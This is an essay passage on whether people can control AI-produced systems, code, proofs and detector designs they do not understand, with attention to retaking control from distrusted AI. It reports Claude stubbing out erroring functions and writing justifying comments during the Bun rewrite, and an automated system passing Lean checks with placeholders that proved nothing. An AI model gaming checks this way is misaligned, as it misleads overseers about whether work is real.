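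Some compilers are closer to Codex than this suggests. *REASONING COMPILER* contrasts rule-based compilers with ones that search at random, such as STOKE. STOKE makes random changes to a short piece of machine code to find a faster version that gives the same results. Nobody chose those instructions for a reason, but for some short pieces STOKE can prove that the new code is equivalent to the old, and people can rely on that proof instead. Correctness checks on a long kernel give much less assurance unless they amount to such a proof.

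The more serious difference between an ordinary compiler and Codex would matter if people were trying to retake control from AI. They could keep a copy of the compiler and use it for decades. But Codex might be part of what they were trying to control, and if they no longer trusted it, they couldn't safely ask it for new kernels. They would be left with old ones that they couldn't easily change.

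### When the parts are part of something larger

Engineers can usually test a chip or kernel on its own. Infrastructure is harder to test because many components interact at once.

Google's data centres have used an AI cooling system that people can control without fully understanding it. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described the system, which ran the cooling in several of the centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings within safety limits. A separate local system checked each choice before carrying it out, and the operators could switch to the old cooling rules at any time.

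The operators could restrict or replace the AI without explaining why it chose a particular setting. As with the grid controller from 2015, though, the old rules would have to still work well enough for whatever the building later contained.

The cooling system also runs alongside other software. Google, for instance, has an AI-written rule that assigns jobs to computers in its data centres, and it chose readable code for that rule. Suppose such a rule moves jobs to whichever machines are coolest, while the cooling system sends more cold air to whichever machines are busiest. An engineer might understand the job-assignment rule completely and still fail to predict how it and the cooling system would behave together.

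A small calculation shows how parts that work well alone can fail together. Imagine several controllers on a power grid that all measure the gap between demand and supply. In each round, each controller adds or removes enough power to close a share $g$ of the gap. With $n$ controllers, a gap of $e$ becomes

$$e' = (1 - ng)e.$$

If $g$ is 0.6, a single controller cuts a shortage of 100 megawatts to 40, and then to 16. Two or three controllers overshoot, but the gap still shrinks. With four, the shortage of 100 becomes a surplus of 140, then a shortage of 196, and the swings keep growing. With $n$ controllers, the gap shrinks only if $ng$ is less than 2.

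Engineers could measure the share of the gap that each controller corrects, add up the shares and see the danger, without knowing why each share is 60%. But an AI-designed controller might correct 20% on a mild evening and 80% in a storm, for reasons nobody knew. Tests in mild weather would then make the four controllers look safe.

### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a half-hour plunge in American share prices. The programs involved were simple enough for their owners to explain, so the crash shows how much trouble interactions between programs can cause on their own.

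American regulators published their explanation on 30 September, nearly five months later. They said a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to share prices and worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began rapidly trading them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

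Each rule makes sense on its own. A seller who limits sales to a share of the volume will usually avoid flooding the market, but on that afternoon much of the volume came from programs trading with one another.

Despite the official account, economists still disagree about how much of the blame for the crash belongs to the large seller, the high-speed traders and Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Sarao with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. They said this had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

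People regained control of the market using only a description of what had gone wrong, long before anyone could explain it. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. In June, more than three months before the official explanation, regulators approved a rule covering the shares of several hundred large companies. If the price of any of these shares moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes.

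This is good evidence that control doesn't require understanding, but a market is unusually easy to pause. People can wait five minutes to sell a share, whereas a power grid has to match supply with demand all the time, and stopping it means a blackout. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, but an electricity company can't undo a power cut.

Grid engineers can sometimes split a failing grid into islands, each with its own power stations, so that a fault in one doesn't bring down the rest. If AI-designed controllers ran the islands, engineers would need to know that each island could balance its own supply and demand after being cut off, but they wouldn't need to explain every decision the controllers made together. They could test an island by disconnecting it on a night when demand is low, with the old controller standing by.

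## What is not understood in software written by AI

A large program can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and when AI has written it, often nobody has read them. A radio chip's layout may be only a few hundred tiles, so engineers can look over all of it even when they cannot explain the chip.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, thought that reading a program was not enough to understand it anyway. In his view, the main thing programmers produce is a theory, in their own heads, of how the program deals with some part of the world. The code and the documents are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can:

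1. say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world outside it;
2. justify why each part is the way it is;
3. fit a new demand into the program by seeing how it resembles things the program already does.

Naur described a team that had written a good compiler. A new team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. They had the annotated code, long design documents, and the original team's advice, but several of their main proposals ignored features that the documents discussed at length, and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure with patches. The original team saw this instantly and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

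Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep producing useful results for years, but people notice that it is dead when they ask for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from the documents alone, and advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh.

By this standard, an AI-written program that no person has ever had a theory of is dead from its first day. Its owners usually have part of a theory, because they know what the program is for, but they can't explain why the code is written as it is or where a change belongs.

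But Naur's "strictly impossible" is a strong claim to rest on a few cases from working life. He himself went on to say that reviving a program would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original, which he counted as a drawback. An AI-written program has no original human theory to match, so any account that fits the code and lets people repair it will do.

### How much code nobody reads

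Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). These are the companies' own counts, and all three sell AI that writes code. The figures also don't measure how much of the code people understand, since engineers can read what AI has written.

Some engineers have mostly stopped reading the code that AI writes. Bodkin and his co-authors quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI developer, known as roon, said that he and his colleagues have to ask one copy of a model to read what another copy has produced. He thought people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* reports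 roon's prediction that many developers will openly admit they no longer fully understand the code they submit. He expects this to cause failures that take more work to debug but that people will eventually fix.

The software engineer Addy Osmani calls this problem "comprehension debt", meaning the growing amount of software in use that its maintainers have not understood. It is a form of Zittrain's intellectual debt, but often easier to fix than the gap in knowledge about how aspirin worked, because a programmer could understand much AI-written code by reading it carefully. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of code may overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything that experts couldn't follow.

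### Reading Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig in a year, before large language models could help. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how he used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) found signs of the translated program inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was probably running on millions of devices.

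The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Suppose that a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour. Reading that much code would take one person

$$\frac{535{,}496}{300} \approx 1{,}785 \text{ hours},$$

or about 45 working weeks of 40 hours. The Rust version is longer, at about 780,000 lines, and would take 65 weeks. The rate of 300 lines is only an assumption, but a reader who was twice as fast would still need more than seven months. At its busiest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of its work would have kept this reader busy for over four hours.

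Ten people could read the Rust version in six and a half weeks, but each would know only a tenth of it. They would need more time together to work out how the parts interact.

People trying to understand Bun's Rust code don't have to start from nothing, because people designed and understood the Zig original. Sumner told Claude to make the Rust look as though a machine had converted the Zig line by line. He says that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new, and he read a lot of the new code himself, with the two versions side by side. In Naur's terms, the programmers kept their theory of the program through the translation. The last Zig version still exists if the team wants to go back to it.

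This advantage may fade. The team plans to rework the code gradually into a more natural Rust style. If AI does most of that work and people read little of it, their memory of the Zig version will help them less each year. A company that had AI write a completely new program of this size would not have this advantage.

### Tests, documents and recorded reasoning

Sumner relied heavily on Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on six platforms before he merged it, but the tests missed 19 known faults.

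One bug came from a line of code that both carried out a step and checked the result. In Zig, the line ran in every version of the program. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust removes checks of that kind from the version that users receive, so the step was removed too. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development broke for some users but worked in the developers' own test versions.

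The team could fix this because they knew what the missing step was for. Tests show that a change has broken something only if someone thought to test for it. They don't show which of several working changes suits the program best, and wrong choices of that kind damaged Naur's compiler.

Documents can supply some of the missing reasons, and this translation project left better records than many human teams do. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn Zig patterns into Rust patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Claude also produced a table of how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory.

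AI can also write down bad reasons. When Sumner wanted the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and began adding long comments to justify workarounds. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He could see that the comments were suspicious because he knew the program, but they might have reassured someone who didn't.

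A complete record of the AI's reasoning would therefore give people a better start than the code alone, but they would have to check the record against the code. They would also have to notice which parts matter, unlike the new compiler team, which missed the reasons even though it had them in writing.

### Understanding that never forms

Engineers normally build much of their theory of a program while writing it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Heidari and Mohseni cite, used an experiment with a new programming library to test what happens when AI does some of the writing.

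The researchers recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, who had used Python every week for at least a year. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They all completed two coding tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Half had an AI chat assistant, and Engineer's Codex reports that the others had only web search and documentation.

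The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Engineer's Codex puts the effect on quiz scores at 0.738 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time.

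How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The groups were small, and because the developers chose their own approach, those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

The trial is good evidence that people can produce working code without forming the understanding that usually comes with it. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' conclusion that it proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial also can't show that a team will fail to understand a large system. The tasks took less than half an hour, and the quiz came straight afterwards. Trio has human authors and good documentation, so a developer who scored 50% could go back and learn the rest. Nobody had to maintain anything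 for a year or make sense of a program that was unfamiliar to everyone.

Two other papers report a similar gap between completing work and understanding it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) studied people using the assistant GitHub Copilot to change existing programs, a task closer to maintenance work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied coding agents, which do more of the work on their own than chat assistants do.

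### Review at a company that doubled its output

Even if the author of some code doesn't understand it, a colleague who reviews it might. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which others can read and comment on before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews at a software company, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The company roughly met this target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

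The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

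These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If they cover roughly the same period as that growth, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The extra code didn't obviously cause trouble. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. After an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than to submit a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. Two weeks is also far too short to reveal the kind of decay that occurred in Naur's compiler over ten years.

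Reviews are an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer can read every line of a change and approve it without comment, or comment on the spelling of a variable without understanding what the change does. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may have changed less.

Bodkin and his co-authors compared public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2024 and mid-2026. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest, some of which may have contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. Futurism, retelling a New York Times report, describes a financial company whose code output increased tenfold, which left a million lines waiting for review. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 83 working weeks to read them.

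### Repairs and a test of understanding

Whether people can repair AI-written code matters more for retaking control than whether they commented on it. In a 2026 experiment by Borg and others, developers took over code that other people had written with AI help, and the study found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. That is encouraging, but the people who wrote the code had worked on it alongside the AI. A program that AI agents wrote while people only checked the results may be harder to take over.

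Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger. But they reported practically no difference in finding and fixing bugs. Because this was a survey, it doesn't show how long the repairs took or whether AI did most of the fixing.

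Bodkin and his co-authors propose testing people's understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work at an AI company and, at short notice, call in the people responsible for it. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, without AI answering for them. Different people could answer different questions, as long as somebody understood each important part. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had learned what they were missing.

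The auditors could check a random sample of the work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a twentieth would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. No company has tried this scheme yet, so nobody knows how many teams would pass.

The proposal also gives a team about two months to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. Naur would probably have thought this possible only if other people who shared the theory were still there to teach it.

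### Old code that people wrote

Human programmers have never fully understood their own large programs either. Sumner reports that the new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. One of them left about three megabytes of memory in use each time a running program bundled a project. After 2,000 rounds of bundling, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. The team, who knew the program best, had tried to fix this in Zig but didn't adopt the change because they found it hard to be confident in it.

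Sumner could still explain why such bugs kept appearing. JavaScript cleans up unused memory automatically, Zig leaves that to the programmer, and Bun has to do both. He chose Rust because it automates much of this cleanup and rejects many of these mistakes before a program runs. Although his understanding was incomplete, he could identify the cause of a whole class of bugs and redesign the program to prevent them. An engineer working on an AI-written program might have to find 128 separate bugs before seeing what they had in common.

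AI can help with that kind of reading. During the translation, a copy of Claude that saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, noticed that one piece of code released memory too early. Another part of the program would keep using that memory and then release it again. A programmer could check Claude's explanation of a few sentences against the code in minutes, whereas finding the fault unaided might have taken days.

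The same help could greatly shorten the 65 weeks of reading. If only a tenth of Bun's code mattered for a particular repair, one person could read that tenth in six and a half weeks. The engineer would need to check that the AI had picked the right tenth, for example by changing something in it and seeing whether the program responded as expected. As with Codex's kernels, people might no longer trust the AI that wrote the program. They would then have to choose what to read using only a different model, older tools and what they already knew about the program.

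## Proofs and scientific results that were checked but not understood

If people stopped trusting an AI, they would struggle to check all of a large program it had written. An AI's mathematical proofs are easier to check, because a small program written by people can check every step. In 2026 mathematicians began to accept solutions to famous problems on this basis, and five physicists accepted one that they say they don't fully understand.

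### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose $f$ is a proof of "if A then B" and $g$ is a proof of "if B then C". Then a proof of "if A then C" is the function that takes a proof $a$ of A and returns

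$$g(f(a)).$$

Lean confirms that $f$ turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and that $g$ turns proofs of B into proofs of C. The check doesn't depend on what A, B and C are about. Long proofs contain many steps roughly as simple as these, and someone who checked a million of them one at a time might learn only that none was wrong.

Even a short proof can be correct without showing why a theorem is true. The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One way to prove this is to notice that if the sum so far is $n^2$, adding the next odd number gives

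$$n^2 + (2n + 1) = (n+1)^2.$$

The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. One proof uses algebra. Adding the next odd number, $2n + 1$, to $n^2$ gives $(n + 1)^2$, so if the rule holds for one number, it holds for the next. It holds for $n = 1$, so it holds for every larger number too. Another proof is to draw a square of dots and see that each odd number forms an L-shaped border, which turns one square into the next. The proof checker Lean would accept the algebra, but many people feel they know why the rule holds only when they see the dots. For a proof with a million steps, nobody may have found the equivalent of the dots, and there may not be one.

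Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, could have a bug. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a certain kind of fluid flow always stays smooth, but mistakenly defines it so that no flow fits the definition. Lean will accept a proof that every such flow stays smooth, and also a proof that every such flow becomes infinitely fast.

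In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that a research team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean. Lean's libraries lacked some of the number theory the disproof needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by listing two deep earlier theorems as unproven assumptions, where any mathematician who reads the statement can see them.

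### Proofs too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. They argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some maps need more than four colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. It must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries.
3. But none of those arrangements can occur in the smallest such map, because anyone who could colour all the smaller maps with four colours could colour this one too.
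4. So no map needs more than four colours.

The computer spent more than a thousand hours on the third step, and nobody could check all its work by hand.

Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko questioned whether this was a proof. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and see for themselves that it works. Nobody could survey this one, so he thought that anyone who accepted it was relying partly on an experiment, which was running the computer. He imagined Martians with a mathematician named Simon, who was so brilliant that the others came to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought people who accept a computer's work are doing something similar, though they may have good evidence that the computer is reliable.

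In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four color theorem's proof that the proof assistant Coq could check, which removed most of the doubt about programming errors. Other mathematicians had already cut the number of arrangements that need checking to 633, but the proof is still far too long for a person to work through.

People did manage to digest a computer's proof of the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had proposed three rules for an operation + and an operation $n$, which we can read as "or" and "not". Two of the rules say that order and grouping don't matter for +. The other is

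$$n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.$$

Robbins asked whether these rules imply all the ordinary laws of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians failed to settle this for about sixty years. In 1996 a program by William McCune, of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days. The proof was short, but its formulas were long strings of nested $n$'s with no visible plan. Bernd Dahn published a more readable version in 1998, and Louis Kauffman published another in 2001, with drawn boxes in place of the $n$'s.

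Nobody has done the same for a 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The question was whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Their proof takes up 200 terabytes. At 2,000 characters a page, someone who read a page a minute would need about 190,000 years to finish it. A separate program checked the proof. The proof consists mostly of cases that the computer ruled out, so it may contain no idea that explains why the limit is 7,825.

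### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents working together found a proof in 88 hours, and another model translated it into the formal language Lean in another 17 hours.

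People can describe the main idea. The fluid spirals into a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. The terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows of this type from infinitely many smooth layers. The layers' combined force was not smooth, and the AI appears to have solved that problem.

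As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had audited the Lean files. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code doesn't match OpenAI's written proof. The code often sets stricter conditions on how fast certain quantities can change, so checking it doesn't show that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

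If so, mathematicians who study the paper are studying an argument that no computer has checked. The AI's comments on Bun's code raised the same problem, because an explanation helps only if it describes the proof or code that works.

Competition between the companies also left less time to improve one AI-written proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had used AI to solve a related problem about fluids without friction. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to Quanta Magazine, they planned to write a more elegant version, but published early after OpenAI heard about their progress.

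OpenAI made a much larger release on 6 October. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, which the company had selected after giving its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had translated many of the proofs into Lean and would pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

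Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156, had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Confirming a statement can be much easier than following its proof. The Riemann Hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. One of the manuscripts claims to prove that none of them has real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake in the statement.

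Zittrain's intellectual debt can evidently compound in mathematics too, because some new results depend on others. One 62-page paper, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem about which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed either of those two results.

Mathematicians can use a result before they understand it. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that an OpenAI proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his research. In a Financial Times report relayed by Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), he said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that mathematicians hadn't finished checking it by late November.

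Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In late October OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that this theory is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the formal statement, backed by about a million lines of Lean, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which they had not released when they announced their decision.

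The largest proof came from Alpöge, who announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself with Anthropic's Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released code but no paper. The code has 17 million lines, which would take someone about 27 years of 40-hour weeks to read at the earlier rate of 300 lines an hour.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Mathlib (Lean's main library) and other Lean users declared "full confidence" in the proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann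 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of those checkers have been proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

Alpöge, who knows the proof best, said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

It is too early to conclude that people can't understand these proofs. The Robbins proof was much smaller, and it took people at least two years to understand. When OpenAI announced its Erdős disproof in May, nine mathematicians had already checked, simplified and improved the argument, and they published a companion paper the same day, according to Park. The new proofs also use a lot of human mathematics. Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani, sees the Riemann proof largely as a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people built. Mathematicians therefore probably already have many of the concepts they need, which counts against McGinn's kind of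 closure. But nine experts can't study 372 groups of results at once as closely as they studied the Erdős disproof.

### Detectors that took months to understand

AI has also designed physics experiments, and physicists have had longer to study these. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves down separate four-kilometre arms and recombine them. A passing wave slightly changes the lengths of the arms, which changes the light that comes out.

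In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published detector designs that an algorithm had found. The search worked roughly like this:

1. The physicists described a large grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, general enough to include many possible detectors. Each part had adjustable numbers, such as how much light a mirror reflects.
2. A program simulated how well a given setting of the numbers would detect waves, allowing for noise and practical limits such as laser power.
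3. The algorithm repeatedly adjusted the numbers to improve the result, starting from many different points.
4. It then removed parts that made little difference.

In simulations, 50 of the designs outperformed the planned LIGO upgrade that the team used as its human baseline. For certain kinds of event, the best could observe up to 50 times as much space as the upgrade could. A wave's strength is inversely proportional to the distance it has travelled, so a detector that can sense waves $k$ times weaker reaches $k$ times as far and covers $k^3$ times the volume. A 50-fold gain requires about 3.7 times the sensitivity, since $3.7^3 \approx 50$.

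Adhikari described the early outputs as a mess that no human being would make. His team needed months to work out what one of them was doing. The algorithm had added a three-kilometre ring, in which light circulates before it leaves the detector, to reduce noise from quantum effects. Russian physicists had described the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment.

The team explained some designs in detail and put all 50 online as a "zoo" for others to study. It isn't clear how many remain unexplained. Nobody has built one, so the simulations may have missed practical problems.

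As with the radio chips, people know the physics and the full parts list of these detectors, but not always why the parts are arranged as they are. The case supports the view that people can come to understand a design later, at least when the parts are familiar and nothing depends on that understanding in the meantime. The algorithm's last step also helped the team, because a design with fewer useless parts is easier to study.

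### Carter's legibility problem

Carter worries that AI will produce scientific knowledge that people can't understand, which he calls the legibility problem. AI scientists might develop concepts that don't match human ones, or report their findings in forms that suit other AI systems. His concern is with the findings, whether or not anyone understands how the AI works. He thinks some legibility will always be essential because discoveries "that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". He sees the main risk as useful discoveries being lost in a mass of output that no institution can process.

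If "interpreted" means "explained", Carter's claim is false. Metformin, his example, has helped patients for decades without a full explanation. Heidari and Mohseni add that doctors used general anaesthesia for over a century without completely understanding how it works, and still use lithium that way. Carter himself describes how chess players trust computer moves that make no sense to them.

The claim is more plausible if it means that people have to know what a discovery is for and how to use it. A doctor needs to know the dose of lithium and the signs of poisoning. Kim could use OpenAI's result because the theorem was readable, even though the proof wasn't. If an AI reported a new drug only in its own notation, hospitals couldn't give the drug to patients.

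Institutions can also require that a result be understood before they act on it. Governments might refuse to spend billions on a strange detector until somebody could explain it. But a government in a race with a rival might choose to fund it without an explanation.

Even the weaker claim assumes that people deploy the discoveries. If AI systems ran the laboratories and factories as well as the research, they could use a discovery without any person interpreting it. Carter fears that illegible discoveries will go unused, but it would be worse for human control if people came to depend on them. He proposes separate AI systems that explain findings and public stores of findings that researchers can question, which would help with both problems.

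### Whether science needs understanding at all

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think most people would use its answers, and should. But nobody could explain why a vaccine from the oracle worked, or continue the work if the oracle were withdrawn. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is lasting understanding shared by a human community. This requires researchers to be able to explain and challenge results, and to keep the skills to work without any particular AI.

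In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) distinguishes science as a tool for solving problems from science as an account of the world that people can follow. He warns that if people could no longer follow that account, they might depend on AI to explain theories as well as produce them, with no obvious way out.

Heidari and Mohseni attribute to Ortmann the opposing view, that relying on AI requires only that it has proved reliable. One argument for this view is that insisting on understanding could delay a cure that AI might find years sooner by working alone, and patients could die in the meantime.

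The two sides disagree less about that patient than it seems. Heidari and Mohseni would also let people use the cure while researchers worked on explaining it, and they accept that in a great emergency speed may matter more than understanding, even in how people do the research. But explaining the cure takes money and people away from finding the next one, and someone who cares only about reliable results might not pay for the explanation.

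Heidari and Mohseni defend the expense partly by saying that understanding is valuable in itself, and that a society can't govern itself if it can't question what it relies on. Their practical reason bears most directly on retaking control. People need to notice and correct failures, which requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the AI under suspicion. They think that, for now, this check needs people who understand.

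Lean is a partial exception, since it lets people check a proof without understanding it. A true theorem also stays true however the world changes. So the case for accepting reliable results without understanding them is strongest in pure mathematics.

Ortmann's view is weaker in medicine and engineering, where reliability is harder to separate from understanding. A change that nobody knew mattered can undo a reliable result, as it did with the Royal Navy's lime juice.

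### Unexplained science and retaking control

Mathematicians who lose confidence in a theorem can stop using it, because a theorem doesn't operate any system. Control becomes a problem when people build on results they don't understand.

Suppose an AI designs a controller for a power grid and proves in Lean that the frequency will stay within safe limits if every power station responds within two seconds. The grid company then wants to connect a station that takes three seconds. Engineers know at once that the guarantee would no longer apply, because the two-second limit is written into the theorem. The naval doctors who replaced lemons with limes had no similar list of the conditions their scurvy treatment depended on.

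The engineers would find it harder to decide what to do next. Someone who understood the proof might see that it used the two-second limit in only one place, where a somewhat longer limit would also work. Engineers without that understanding could change the two to a three in the Lean code and see which steps failed. They might repair a single failed step, but if ten thousand failed, they would probably have to reject the station, return to an older controller or ask an AI for a new proof, which they could check without trusting the AI.

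Experimental results would give engineers less to work with. If AI had discovered the material in the grid's batteries, and nobody knew why it held its charge, no formal statement would list the temperatures at which it would stop holding it. Engineers could test the material at many temperatures but might never think to test it in damp conditions.

Understanding a proof also lets people do new things with it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians would find many new uses, some of them practical, for the ideas in OpenAI's 372 groups of results if they understood them. Until then, they can apply the theorems as stated, but would often need AI again to prove a slightly different one. If people lost control of that AI, they would find it much harder to redesign anything based on the theorems.

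They would also need enough mathematicians to attempt it. Park argues that a country can't produce such people on demand, because their training takes years and they learn from others who already have the skill. He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He mainly blames budget cuts and institutional turmoil, but also the belief that there is no reason to pay people for what machines can do. A country that lost most of its number theorists could still run the checkers on the Riemann proof, but it would have few people who could tell whether the next formal statement matched the intended claim.

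## What happened when people studied systems no one had understood

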